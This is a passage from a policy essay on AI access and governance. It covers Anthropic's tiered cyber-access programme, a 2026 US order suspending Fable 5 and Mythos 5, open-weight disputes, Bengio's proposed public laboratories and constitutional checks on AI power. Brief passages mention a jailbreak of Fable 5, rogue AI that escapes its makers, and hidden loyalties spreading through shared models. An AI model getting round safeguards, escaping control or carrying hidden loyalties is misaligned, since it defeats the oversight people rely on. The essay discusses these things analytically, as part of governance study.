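A threshold also restrains only the developers that adopt it. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek released an updated version of its open-weight model R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so the scores don't show that R1 was as dangerous, but if it was, Anthropic's precautions did not reduce the risk from R1.

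### Claude Mythos: who got access

The largest trial of graduated access so far began in early April 2026 with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it chose organisations to use it for defence under a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

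Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It also said that the safeguards needed for a general release did not yet exist. Yet within ten days it had released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with filters on dangerous subjects. Anthropic, the American and British governments and several private groups had spent thousands of hours trying to break those filters, but Anthropic itself judged when they were good enough.

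Choosing partners by the number of people at risk is a sensible way to start, because one fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. But it also favours organisations that are already large. Amazon and Google, both major investors in Anthropic, got the model in the first round, while small security firms could not apply.

In October Anthropic began granting access by application instead of invitation. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three access tiers with looser filters on Mythos and several other models.

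| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
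| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An individual must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. Organisations that want to run test attacks must also check their staff's backgrounds and control the devices they use. Most then need outside evidence of competence, such as professional certificates. Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse, but exempts some customers. No tier permits extortion or the mass destruction of data. Approval for security work leaves the biology filters in place, and life scientists apply through a separate programme.

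The lowest tier partly answers the complaint about size, since a volunteer who maintains free software can get a decision in about two days. A small hospital with no security staff gains little from permission to use a model, but Anthropic also lets approved security firms use it for their customers.

OpenAI started by letting people apply for access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that people who passed stricter checks would get stronger capabilities, and that the highest tier would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted model. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered everyone help with secure programming, gave verified defenders looser filters for tasks such as analysing malicious software, and reserved a special version for authorised test attacks. Accepting applications reaches more defenders sooner than sending invitations, but it depends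 more on the company's ability to recognise a false application.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it could not check customers' nationality in real time.

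The order did not specify the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations in late June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) put the interruption at 18 days. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

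Shevlane's critics had worried about the power of developers. In June the government used the same controls to take a defensive tool away from hospitals and software maintainers around the world with one letter. Nobody could have cut them off from a model they had already downloaded. Shevlane hoped that developers would deny their models to repressive governments, but a developer has much less freedom to refuse the government of the country it operates in.

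Better identity checks would have made the order less disruptive, since Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. They would also have made the order easier to enforce against foreigners, and would make similar orders easier to enforce against any other group a government wanted to exclude.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It gives its own applicants for access weaker protection. Applicants it refuses may apply again after seven days, and the company may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. The published rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company.

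### What the delay is for

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks restrictions can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability. In an April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she argues that the first model with a given capability is expensive to build, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. She calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer".

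*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, is about how to use that time. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. People can prevent harmful use, defend against it when it happens, or limit the damage afterwards. For example, police can arrest gangs that launch cyberattacks on hospitals, engineers can fix the software, and administrators can keep backups so that doctors can keep working.

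Estimates of the buffer's length vary. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. In October 2025 it put the average lag at around three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Ability in one dangerous field may spread faster or more slowly than that average. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or about 8 to 14 months after the first partners got Mythos in April. It warned that these companies might release their models without safeguards.

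The table applies these lags to the dates when Anthropic widened access. The last column uses invented numbers, with the first partners starting from a list of 10,000 flaws and repairing half of the remaining ones every two months.

| Similar model becomes available without safeguards | Head start for partners from April | Head start for partners from June | Head start for users verified in October | Flaws still open |
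|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 (3 months) | 3 months | 1 month | None; they are 3 months late | About 3,500 |
| December 2026 (8 months) | 8 months | 6 months | 2 months | About 625 |
| June 2027 (14 months) | 14 months | 12 months | 8 months | About 80 |

With a three-month lag, a cautious expansion of access gives most defenders the model after the attackers have it. Faster repairs help as much as a longer lag. If the partners repaired half the remaining flaws every month, 1,250 would be open after three months, the same number as after six months at the slower rate. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws is now the bottleneck in computer security, so funding the volunteers who maintain free software may do more good than another month of restriction.

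The outlook is much less favourable in biology, because none of the lags in the table is long enough to put clean air and fast vaccines in place. Restricting access can delay the danger, but not for long enough to prepare these defences unless governments also slow the development of open models with the same abilities.

The buffer can also help decide when a restriction should end. Once an open-weight model has the same capability, a closed model's filters mostly hinder honest users, because attackers can use the open model or buy resold access. A company may still have reasons to keep its filters, such as avoiding lawsuits, but it should have to review each restriction when a comparable open model appears and justify any it keeps.

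### Howard's power gap

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, rejected graduated access before most of it existed. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to proposals to license the development of frontier models. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can design to be impossible to misuse. He argues that regulators who insist on safety will therefore allow the public only a narrow service, while people inside a few companies keep the full model. Those people can use it to build better models, so their lead grows. Everyone who wants money or power then tries to join those companies, take control of them or steal from them. Howard expects such a gap to end in violence or subservience.

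Howard also says that nobody can stop models from spreading, but he expects the stolen copies to reach governments, rich companies and organised crime, while people who obey the law make do with the public service. The companies could therefore keep their advantage over the public even if thieves can easily copy the weights. This is a plausible result of banning open weights, but it is less plausible while anyone can legally download a model that is a few months behind the best.

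The Mythos releases support him only in part. Anthropic does decide who gets the stronger of two versions, but the difference between them is narrow. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model and differ where the public version's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, the restricted version scored 75.3% and the public one 74.6%. A chemist or programmer working outside the restricted fields loses almost nothing by using the public version. The gap between Anthropic and all its customers is larger, and opening the top tier to more people would not close it, since only the company can retrain the model freely or run it without limits on its own hardware.

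Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead, with liability for the people responsible and better security for dangerous equipment such as DNA printers. These are good measures, and governments could combine them with limits on a few capabilities. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing a forecast of less than a 1% chance that transformative artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2043. That estimate now looks far too low, which weakens his case for waiting but makes the power gap more urgent.

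### The letters of July 2026

Much richer supporters took up Howard's argument three years later. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, urged American policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. It began with 25 signatories, among them Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face, and had more than 270 by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights encourage competition and let customers keep control of their data. They concede that nobody can recall a published model, but think defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, of which the events of June were a recent example.

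Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter. OpenAI and Google signed, although both depend on selling access to closed models. The letter did not commit them to publishing anything. Both sides of this dispute have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs an open model, and Anthropic loses customers when they switch to one.

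Three days after the letter, Amodei replied in a statement from Anthropic that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also wants to stop industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation shortens the adaptation buffer, and Amodei believes it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique but accept legal action against unlawful copying.

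Neither side wants a general ban, and they differ mainly over what evidence should justify a restriction. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wants the evidence before release, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. He doubts that wide access always favours defenders, and again gives biology as the most likely exception. He has the better argument on the most dangerous capabilities, because waiting for a demonstrated harm could mean waiting until a pandemic has begun.

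But Amodei's position is closer to a ban than he admits. A mandatory test is meaningful only if some models fail it, and a developer whose open model fails cannot publish it. Closed models can pass more easily because their developers can add monitoring. Amodei also says that testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement. Without that agreement, American developers would withhold models while Chinese developers kept publishing theirs.

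A second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July. It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says they were concerned about automated AI research combined with intense competition between companies. The two letters are compatible, since a government could slow development of the most advanced models and leave weaker ones open.

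Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objects to that combination. He expects a two-tier arrangement in which AI becomes part of everything while a few companies build the most advanced systems and help write the rules for them. His criticism also applies to graduated access, because a company that runs a fair application process still owns the model and the data centre.

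### Who should decide?

*Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues, separates four things that "democratising AI" can mean, which both sides of the July dispute tend to blur: letting more people use AI, help develop it, share its profits, or have a say in how it is governed. Open release helps with use and development. It does little for governance, because the developer usually decides whether to publish, and a few executives make that decision for everyone who will live with the results. Shevlane made a similar point in 2022, adding that open release can undermine collective control because a community cannot enforce rules on software that anyone can alter.

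By this standard, a decision to restrict a model could be democratic if voters made it, and a company's decision to give one away could be undemocratic. This does not justify the restrictions of 2026, because neither Anthropic's customers nor the public voted on them. Those restrictions would be more legitimate if outsiders had a say in the rules and could challenge individual decisions.

Appeals are worth having, but they also let some criminals in, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 20 of them are criminals. The reviewers catch 90% of the criminals and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest applicants. They turn away 18 criminals and 499 honest people, so about 97% of the people they refuse are honest. If everyone they refuse appeals, and the appeal panel admits 80% of the honest applicants and 10% of the criminals, then 399 more honest people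 get access, and the number of criminals with access rises from two to about four.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the capability. For confirming flaws and studying malicious software, giving 399 more defenders access is probably worth letting in two more criminals. For test attacks on power grids, giving two more criminals access could be a disaster. Appeals should therefore be quick and generous at the lowest tier and much stricter at the highest. The panel would need to see the company's reasons, and it should not depend on the company for its budget.

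Having an outsider control the rules is harder to arrange, because the most obvious outsider is a government. Anthropic already reviews applications for its highest tier together with the US government. That limits the company's discretion, but it also gives more power to officials who cut off both models in June without publishing their evidence. If the operator of the Dutch power grid applied for Specialized Access, an American company and the American government would decide, and the Dutch regulator would have no vote.

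## Bengio and others: a network of publicly governed laboratories

The Dutch regulator would have no vote because an American company owns the model. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, wants democracies to have very advanced AI that no single company or government controls. He proposes building it in several non-profit laboratories in different countries, with public money and joint oversight.

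Bengio set out this plan in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), published in the *Journal of Democracy*. He favours regulation but thinks that some kinds, including licensing and limits on the open release of very powerful models, could harm democracy. If only a few laboratories may work on the most dangerous systems, the people who control them "may wield dangerously excessive power". But in a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says that publishing weights helps to share power but makes it impossible to keep capable models from bad actors. His plan therefore focuses on who runs the few laboratories, and for what purpose.

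### A defence against rogue AI

Bengio calls the laboratories a Plan B, because even good regulation will have gaps. Some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies will cut corners to keep up with rivals, and terrorists will ignore the law. The laboratories would develop AI that can protect people from "rogue AIs", his term for any powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a human chose them. The term covers a terrorist's system as well as one that has escaped its makers. One of his examples is a cyberattack by millions of computer viruses, coordinated in ways that no human team could manage. He thinks people facing an enemy smarter than themselves would need help from AI that is also smarter than they are.

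The laboratories would thus have to build AI systems very similar to the ones they are meant to guard against. Bengio admits that nobody knows how to make an AI that is certain to be safe. A defensive system could go rogue if its operators lost control of it or if one of them seized it. Much of his design is meant to limit the damage if that happens.

### Why several laboratories, and who would run them

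If the only country with the most advanced AI stopped being a democracy, everyone else would be in danger. If several countries had laboratories at a similar level, the others could resist. Bengio also expects several teams with different approaches to learn faster than one, provided they share their results. Defences against computer viruses and pathogens need many governments to cooperate in any case, because both spread across borders.

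Bengio does not want companies to run the laboratories, because investors expect a company to keep increasing its market share. A company would hide important discoveries from the other laboratories and might pull far ahead of them. It would also want to sell AI that can act on its own, because such AI has many more commercial uses than a safer system that cannot. Governments have temptations of their own, such as using AI to dominate other countries or defeat political opponents at home.

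Bengio's proposal still depends on government funding, so he wants democracies to negotiate that funding together and forbid the laboratories from using AI to seek military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards, coordinate the laboratories and perhaps pool their computing power. He would link it to a global institution such as the United Nations to prevent a few rich countries from gaining power at the expense of poorer ones.

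The ban on seeking dominance is the hardest of these rules to enforce. Bengio expects the laboratories to work closely with their members' national-security agencies, which would help deploy the defences. But an agency that learns how a defensive system works could build an offensive one in its own laboratory, where the network's rules do not apply.

### What stays secret

The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but not publish their defensive methods or any advance in AI capabilities. Bengio expects the makers of rogue systems to rely on the latest published research, so secrecy would help the defenders stay ahead. Universities and companies would receive safe applications, such as medical ones, and all countries would probably receive some of the safety methods.

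Deciding which findings belong in which group is difficult. Bengio explained in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* (2024) that sharing general methods for evaluating risk makes everybody safer. But a technical guardrail has to predict harm, and better prediction takes a more capable AI. Publishing a better guardrail could therefore help somebody build a more capable AI.

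Secrecy also weakens the democratic control that Bengio wants, because voters cannot judge work they cannot see. The network could publish its budgets, votes, accidents and use of computing power without revealing its methods, and let inspectors from other member countries see the rest. Voters would still have to trust the inspectors, but foreign inspectors have less reason than the host government's officials to hide a laboratory's failures, and a secret national project has no check of this kind.

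### Containing a captured laboratory

If an authoritarian government takes over one of five laboratories and orders it to attack other countries, that laboratory starts without a technical lead because the other four already have its discoveries. They can stop sharing new work with it and use their own AI to defend against it.

The umbrella organisation would have to limit each country's share of the computing hardware as well as spread the knowledge. If the five laboratories have equal computing power and one is captured, the four loyal ones together have four times as much as it does. But if the captured laboratory hosts 60% of the network's computing, it has one and a half times as much as the other four combined.

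Sharing also creates a danger. If one laboratory's model contains a hidden loyalty and the others build on that model, their models may inherit the loyalty, and all five would then fail from the same cause. The laboratories could reduce this risk by training their models separately, but that would multiply the cost.

The balance also works better against some attacks than others. Four friendly AI systems might protect a power grid from a hostile one, but they could not recall a pathogen once someone had released it.

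### More laboratories, more chances of theft

The laboratories need models of similar ability to balance one another, so a thief needs to steal from only one of them. The table assumes, for illustration, that each laboratory independently has a 2% chance of having its model's weights stolen in a given year.

| Laboratories | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Chance in ten years | Yearly risk per laboratory that would keep the total at 2% |
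|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 45% | 0.67% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 64% | 0.40% |
| 10 | 18% | 87% | 0.20% |

Each of five laboratories would have to be about five times as secure as a single one to keep the total risk the same. If four laboratories cut their risk to 0.4% each, one careless laboratory that stayed at 5% would still bring the total to 6.5%. Giving every laboratory a different model would protect some of the network's secrets, but a criminal could do much the same harm with any of them.

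The risk from theft depends on how good the network's models are. A thief gains little by stealing models that are a year behind those anyone can download. The risk becomes serious if the network's models reach the frontier, which they must do for the network to counterbalance a hostile company or state.

The network could keep model weights at fewer sites and let the other laboratories use the models over a secure connection, but the hosts could then cut those laboratories off. Three sites with weights seem like a reasonable compromise, because any two hosts could still oppose the third and the risk of theft would be well below that of five equally secure sites.

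### Three risks instead of two

In the 2024 paper, Bengio wrote that governments must address all of AI's risks at the same time, and that dealing with one but not the others could be "a monumental mistake". A country that races to build human-level AI before its adversaries may protect itself from them, but it gives enormous power to whoever controls the winning system and leaves less time to make that system safe.

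By then Bengio was more open to state control. He suggested that companies might do their most advanced work under a secured government umbrella and sell safe products based on it. He also still wanted a network of non-profit laboratories that governments would fund at arm's length. His model was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He called it non-governmental, but its member states govern it through a council, so it is a better precedent for governments sharing control than for independence from them.

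In his December 2025 essay *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio divides the catastrophic risks of AI into destructive chaos from weak actors, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to rogue AIs. He argues that societies will flourish with AI only if they recognise these risks as global and manage the most powerful AI as a global public good.

This is clearer than the 2023 essay, which used "rogue AI" for both a terrorist's weapon and a system that nobody controls. The difference matters because restricting access may keep AI from a terrorist, and spreading access may check a would-be dictator, but neither makes the AI obey the people who have it. Spreading access also gives more people the chance to lose control of it. Bengio's laboratories would at least work directly on keeping AI under control, without a product to sell.

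In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview Transformer published in early 2026, Bengio says AI's ability to help hackers has grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them. He also thinks the media and public give too little attention to politicians who might use AI to strengthen their hold on power. He is optimistic about an international agreement, because every country wants the others to follow rules. But as he noted in 2024, governments have no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty.

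### The multinational blueprint

In November 2025 Bengio and 28 co-authors published a plan with more practical detail, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025). It proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries that have strong researchers, data and computing but cannot stay at the frontier alone. At present these countries must either depend on American or Chinese AI or fall behind.

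Open-weight models only partly free countries from dependence on foreign AI companies. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for an end to open releases once the models become dangerous enough. Restrictions meant to stop criminals would then also leave countries dependent on those companies. In June 2026, less than seven months after this warning, an American order barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models.

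The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than its member states, because a good laboratory needs many experts in one place. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and might receive rights to use the models in proportion to their contributions. Governments would supervise the managers but let them act quickly, without waiting for every member to agree. Precedents include CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus and the satellite organisation Intelsat.

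Bengio and others do not decide whether the partnership would license its models, run them centrally or publish them, although this choice would largely determine how easily criminals could use the models. They expect disagreements among members to make it hard to withhold a technology from everybody else. Those disagreements would be a useful check on a monopoly, but they could also stop the partnership from withholding a model that was too dangerous to release.

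Their security advice focuses on the risks of using foreign data centres. If the partnership used a data centre in a non-member country, or one that a foreign company owned, whoever controlled it could steal the partnership's work, tamper with its models or cut off its access. The same reasoning applies between members. If France hosted the only core facility, Canada would depend on France much as it now depends on the United States. A treaty would help, but a second facility in another country would protect Canada better. All the members would also still depend on American chips for some time.

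The rule against seeking dominance is much weaker than it was in 2023. The blueprint promises members stronger armed forces, an advantage for their industries and more leverage in negotiations. It even treats the licence for Meta's open-weight Llama models as a drawback because it forbids most military uses. A country can build an army strong enough to deter an attack without seeking dominance, and governments are unlikely to spend billions for purely altruistic reasons. But a rival cannot easily tell a defensive AI programme from an offensive one, so the partnership could contribute to the arms race that Bengio wanted to avoid.

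### What the partnership would cost

The bridge powers would start far behind in computing power. According to the blueprint, in October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had about 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 between them.

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
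| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projections assume that training costs keep multiplying by 2.4 each year and cluster costs by 1.9. At those rates, one training run would cost about $38 billion by 2030 and one cluster about $74 billion. The authors caution that the underlying estimates are unreliable. They also mention that Amodei had expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times their own figure.

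The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. That is roughly the projected price of one leading cluster in 2028, not counting staff or later clusters. The gigafactories' chips would also be split across five sites. Engineers can train a model across several sites, but Abecassis and colleagues accept that keeping the chips together still gives a small advantage.

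American companies spend far more. Fortune reported in October 2026 ("Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...") that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year and Alphabet up to $205 billion. The partnership would not have to match those sums, because much of the equipment they buy serves customers. Abecassis and colleagues also hope to save money through better research, as DeepSeek did. But companies now use AI to speed up their own research, so a laboratory with less computing power can run only smaller models and fewer automated researchers.

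Talent looks more promising at first. The authors count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That total includes people who left for American companies long ago and would need a reason to return. Bengio is trying to give them one. Craig Scott reports in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (2026) that Bengio has written an open letter asking workers at frontier companies to consider leaving. If many did, a public laboratory could hire them, though the prospect of military work might deter some.

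Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, thinks middle powers should stop pursuing an independence they cannot achieve and build partnerships around what each does well. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* similarly urges Britain and Canada to work together on putting AI to practical use. Both would be much cheaper than building frontier models. They make sense if foreign suppliers remain reliable, which was easier to assume before June 2026. Countries could also use foreign models for ordinary work and keep a weaker public model for services that must not stop.

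### One international project

A single international project would have only one set of weights to guard and one budget to fund. If governments also banned rival projects, the people running it could pause after a dangerous result without fear that a competitor would overtake them. A network can pause only if all its members agree, and a member that keeps working in secret could gain a lead.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively concludes that such a project is the most desirable feasible way to govern the arrival of superintelligence. It says greater government involvement could improve security, but could also bring bureaucracy, slower innovation and the abuse of concentrated power. Forethought expects its version to be more feasible than a project led by the UN, and to need fewer concessions to authoritarian countries. But it would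 be less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose absence could lead to a race or a conflict.

The case for a single project is strongest if the main danger is losing control of the AI, because a race between projects makes losing control more likely. The case is weakest if the main danger is a coup, because the ban on rivals would mean that anyone who captured the project faced no comparable AI.

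Commercial versions of a shared project are meant to raise more money. Public AI (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI", an international laboratory with public and private partners. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes a private company with shareholders around the world and legal protections to deter governments from seizing it. The company would still have to obey its home country's laws, and that government could stop its products or shut down its most advanced work. Foreign shareholders might receive dividends but have no say in an emergency. Both versions would also bring back the commercial pressure that Bengio wanted to keep out.

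### Several national projects

A government can start a national project this year without a treaty, pay for it from its own budget and make named officials answerable to its own voters. If five countries do this independently, no single coup or mistake compromises all five projects, and their separately trained models are less likely to share a hidden flaw than models from five laboratories that exchange everything. Each country can also respond to an attack without the risk of another's veto.

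Those advantages are real for the United States and China, but much smaller for countries that cannot afford to develop frontier AI alone. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that no middle power can. National projects also have the strongest reason to race, since each government fears what the others will do if they finish first. And they do little to protect citizens from their own government, which would control the laboratory, the inspectors and the secrecy rules.

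A network of about three sites seems better than either alternative for democracies that already trust one another. It gives them some protection if one member turns authoritarian, without requiring every country to build its own frontier programme. But it cannot end the race with American companies and China, so its members would still have to choose between moving carefully and keeping up. If those rivals agreed to a verified pause, the argument for one international project would become much stronger.

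### What exists in December 2026

Governments have so far backed one laboratory of roughly the kind Bengio described: LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that he launched in June 2025. It is developing Scientist AI, a system without memory or goals of its own that is supposed to act as a check on other models. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reports that LawZero raised about US$30 million from its first donors and later won a major grant from the Gates Foundation.

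LawZero (2026) announced on 16 September that Canada and Germany would provide it with up to C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) adds that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada. This is a large sum for safety research, but even if a Canadian dollar were worth as much as an American one, it would cover less than a third of the blueprint's projected cost of one leading training run in 2026. Amazon's capital budget for the year works out to about the same amount every 12 hours.

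LawZero receives money from two governments, which should make it harder for either of them to control. But its offices in Montreal and Berlin belong to one organisation, so they cannot contain each other's failures as separate laboratories could. A network would need at least one more laboratory with its own management, computing power and models.

LawZero says that its non-profit form insulates it from market and government pressures, but its funding makes that harder. In July it accepted a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which sells chips to many of the developers whose systems Scientist AI might have to criticise. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the public investment would help ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026),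 the February announcement that named LawZero as a possible partner, was mostly about competitiveness and reducing dependence on foreign technology. This doesn't prove that any donor influences the research, but a laboratory that needs more money every few years has a reason not to offend its funders.

Germany also intends to join a French-led military AI centre, along with Italy, Poland and Sweden, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). The centre should be fully operational during 2027 and is meant to "accelerate AI readiness in support of operations". It plans to share experience and develop practical tools, so it is not a rival frontier laboratory. But Germany will also be funding LawZero, and the German armed forces may want LawZero's methods. The funding agreement would need to specify which requests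 LawZero must refuse, and who decides if Germany and Canada disagree.

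## Constitutional checks on governments and AI companies

A funding agreement can list requests that LawZero must refuse, but the list has little effect unless someone outside the lab can enforce it. Constitutions address the same problem in governments by giving different people control of the army, the budget and the courts, so anyone who wants to misuse one of these needs help from people who may say no. Several researchers want to divide authority over AI similarly.

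*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) develops this idea most fully. It describes a society of four actors: People, the State, Enterprises and AI. The first three correspond roughly to Buterin's big mob, big government and big business. The gorilla in the title is AI, an actor so powerful that the others have to adjust to it.

Something counts as an actor here if others must plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily overrule it. Calling AI an actor in this sense does not imply that it is conscious or a legal person. For example, when a British government system wrongly flagged about 200,000 benefit claims as possible fraud, claimants had no real way to contest the result, because frontline staff relied on the same system.

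### Five kinds of power

Each actor can hold five kinds of power. The examples in the table come from the paper.

| Kind of power | People | State | Enterprises | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic: control of money and resources | Work, buying | Taxes, spending | Capital, prices | Automated purchasing |
| Epistemic: control of data and what counts as fact | Citizens' expertise | Statistics, research funding | Private data and algorithms | Inferences, synthetic data |
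| Narrative: influence over how people interpret facts | Culture, social movements | Public information, censorship | Marketing, platform design | Choosing what people see |
| Authoritative: commands that people accept as legitimate | Voting, juries | Courts, police | Contracts, management | Decisions that people delegate to it |
| Physical: force and control of movement | Protest, self-defence | Army, police | Factories, logistics | Robots, control of machinery |

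Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues focus mostly on epistemic power because it leads to the other kinds of power. Whoever controls the data can beat competitors, choose the evidence ministers see and help pick military targets.

AI fits this scheme less well than the other three actors. In a constitution, a check is a power that one branch uses to stop another from doing wrong. The paper lists some real checks, such as voting, strikes and antitrust enforcement. But its examples of AI checking the other actors include price manipulation, misinformation and moving too fast for regulators, which are harms rather than checks. Calling AI an actor may also understate its owners' responsibility. The British system could affect all those claimants only because officials chose to use it and trusted its results.

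### What to centralise and what to disperse

The framework takes its structure from James Madison, who led the design of the American constitution. Central bodies would provide stability, which includes protection from catastrophe and from domination by any one actor. Local and competing bodies would provide "aspiration", meaning the freedom to experiment and pursue one's own aims.

The central institutions would be independent oversight bodies with the power to subpoena evidence from companies and agencies. Organisations that use AI would owe a duty to the people it affects, much as company directors owe one to shareholders. The law would bar AI entirely from some decisions, perhaps including criminal sentencing and asylum. Governments would also build public AI infrastructure, so that they and their citizens did not depend entirely on companies.

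Other powers would stay dispersed. A community could assess an AI system's likely effects and reject it. Open-source, public and private developers would compete. People could override AI in high-stakes decisions, and any authority a law gave an AI would expire unless legislators renewed it.

Under this proposal, governments would centralise more functions for a while if AI advanced fast enough to threaten the whole system, then give them back once the rules became too rigid. The triggers for these shifts, such as a level of market concentration, would be set in advance. That is sensible, but a would-be dictator would also ask for temporary emergency powers, and the proposal leaves open who would decide that the emergency was over.

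### A dangerous model and an emergency power

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues apply their scheme to platforms, employers and governments, but not to misuse by individuals. Suppose a company learns from its own tests that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but prepares to release it anyway. An oversight body could subpoena the results, repeat the tests on public computers and order the company to delay the release. If directors had hidden the results, a court could punish them for failing in their duty to the people at risk.

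The dispersed half of the scheme helps much less. A town could veto the model and still be infected by a virus made in the next town. Competition between open and closed developers limits domination, but an open developer with an equally capable model could put it beyond the oversight body's reach with one upload. The centre would have to set limits for every developer, and the paper has no rule for deciding which capabilities need limits.

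The paper is more specific about abuses by governments. In a crisis, a state may use AI to trace people's contacts or predict crimes, then carry on after the crisis has passed. The paper proposes sunset clauses that end such programmes automatically, review boards that can revoke permission, and compulsory public reports. The sunset clause matters most because it ends the surveillance if legislators cannot agree to renew it. A frightened majority could still renew the programme every time, and a government that no longer obeys its courts could ignore the deadline.

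The same safeguards would have changed the American order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. The order could still have taken effect immediately, but a review board could have demanded the evidence and compared the alleged jailbreak with what other public models could do. If the order had been set to expire after seven days unless the board approved it, the government would have had to persuade the board or restore access 11 days sooner.

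### Allen and Weyl's two perils

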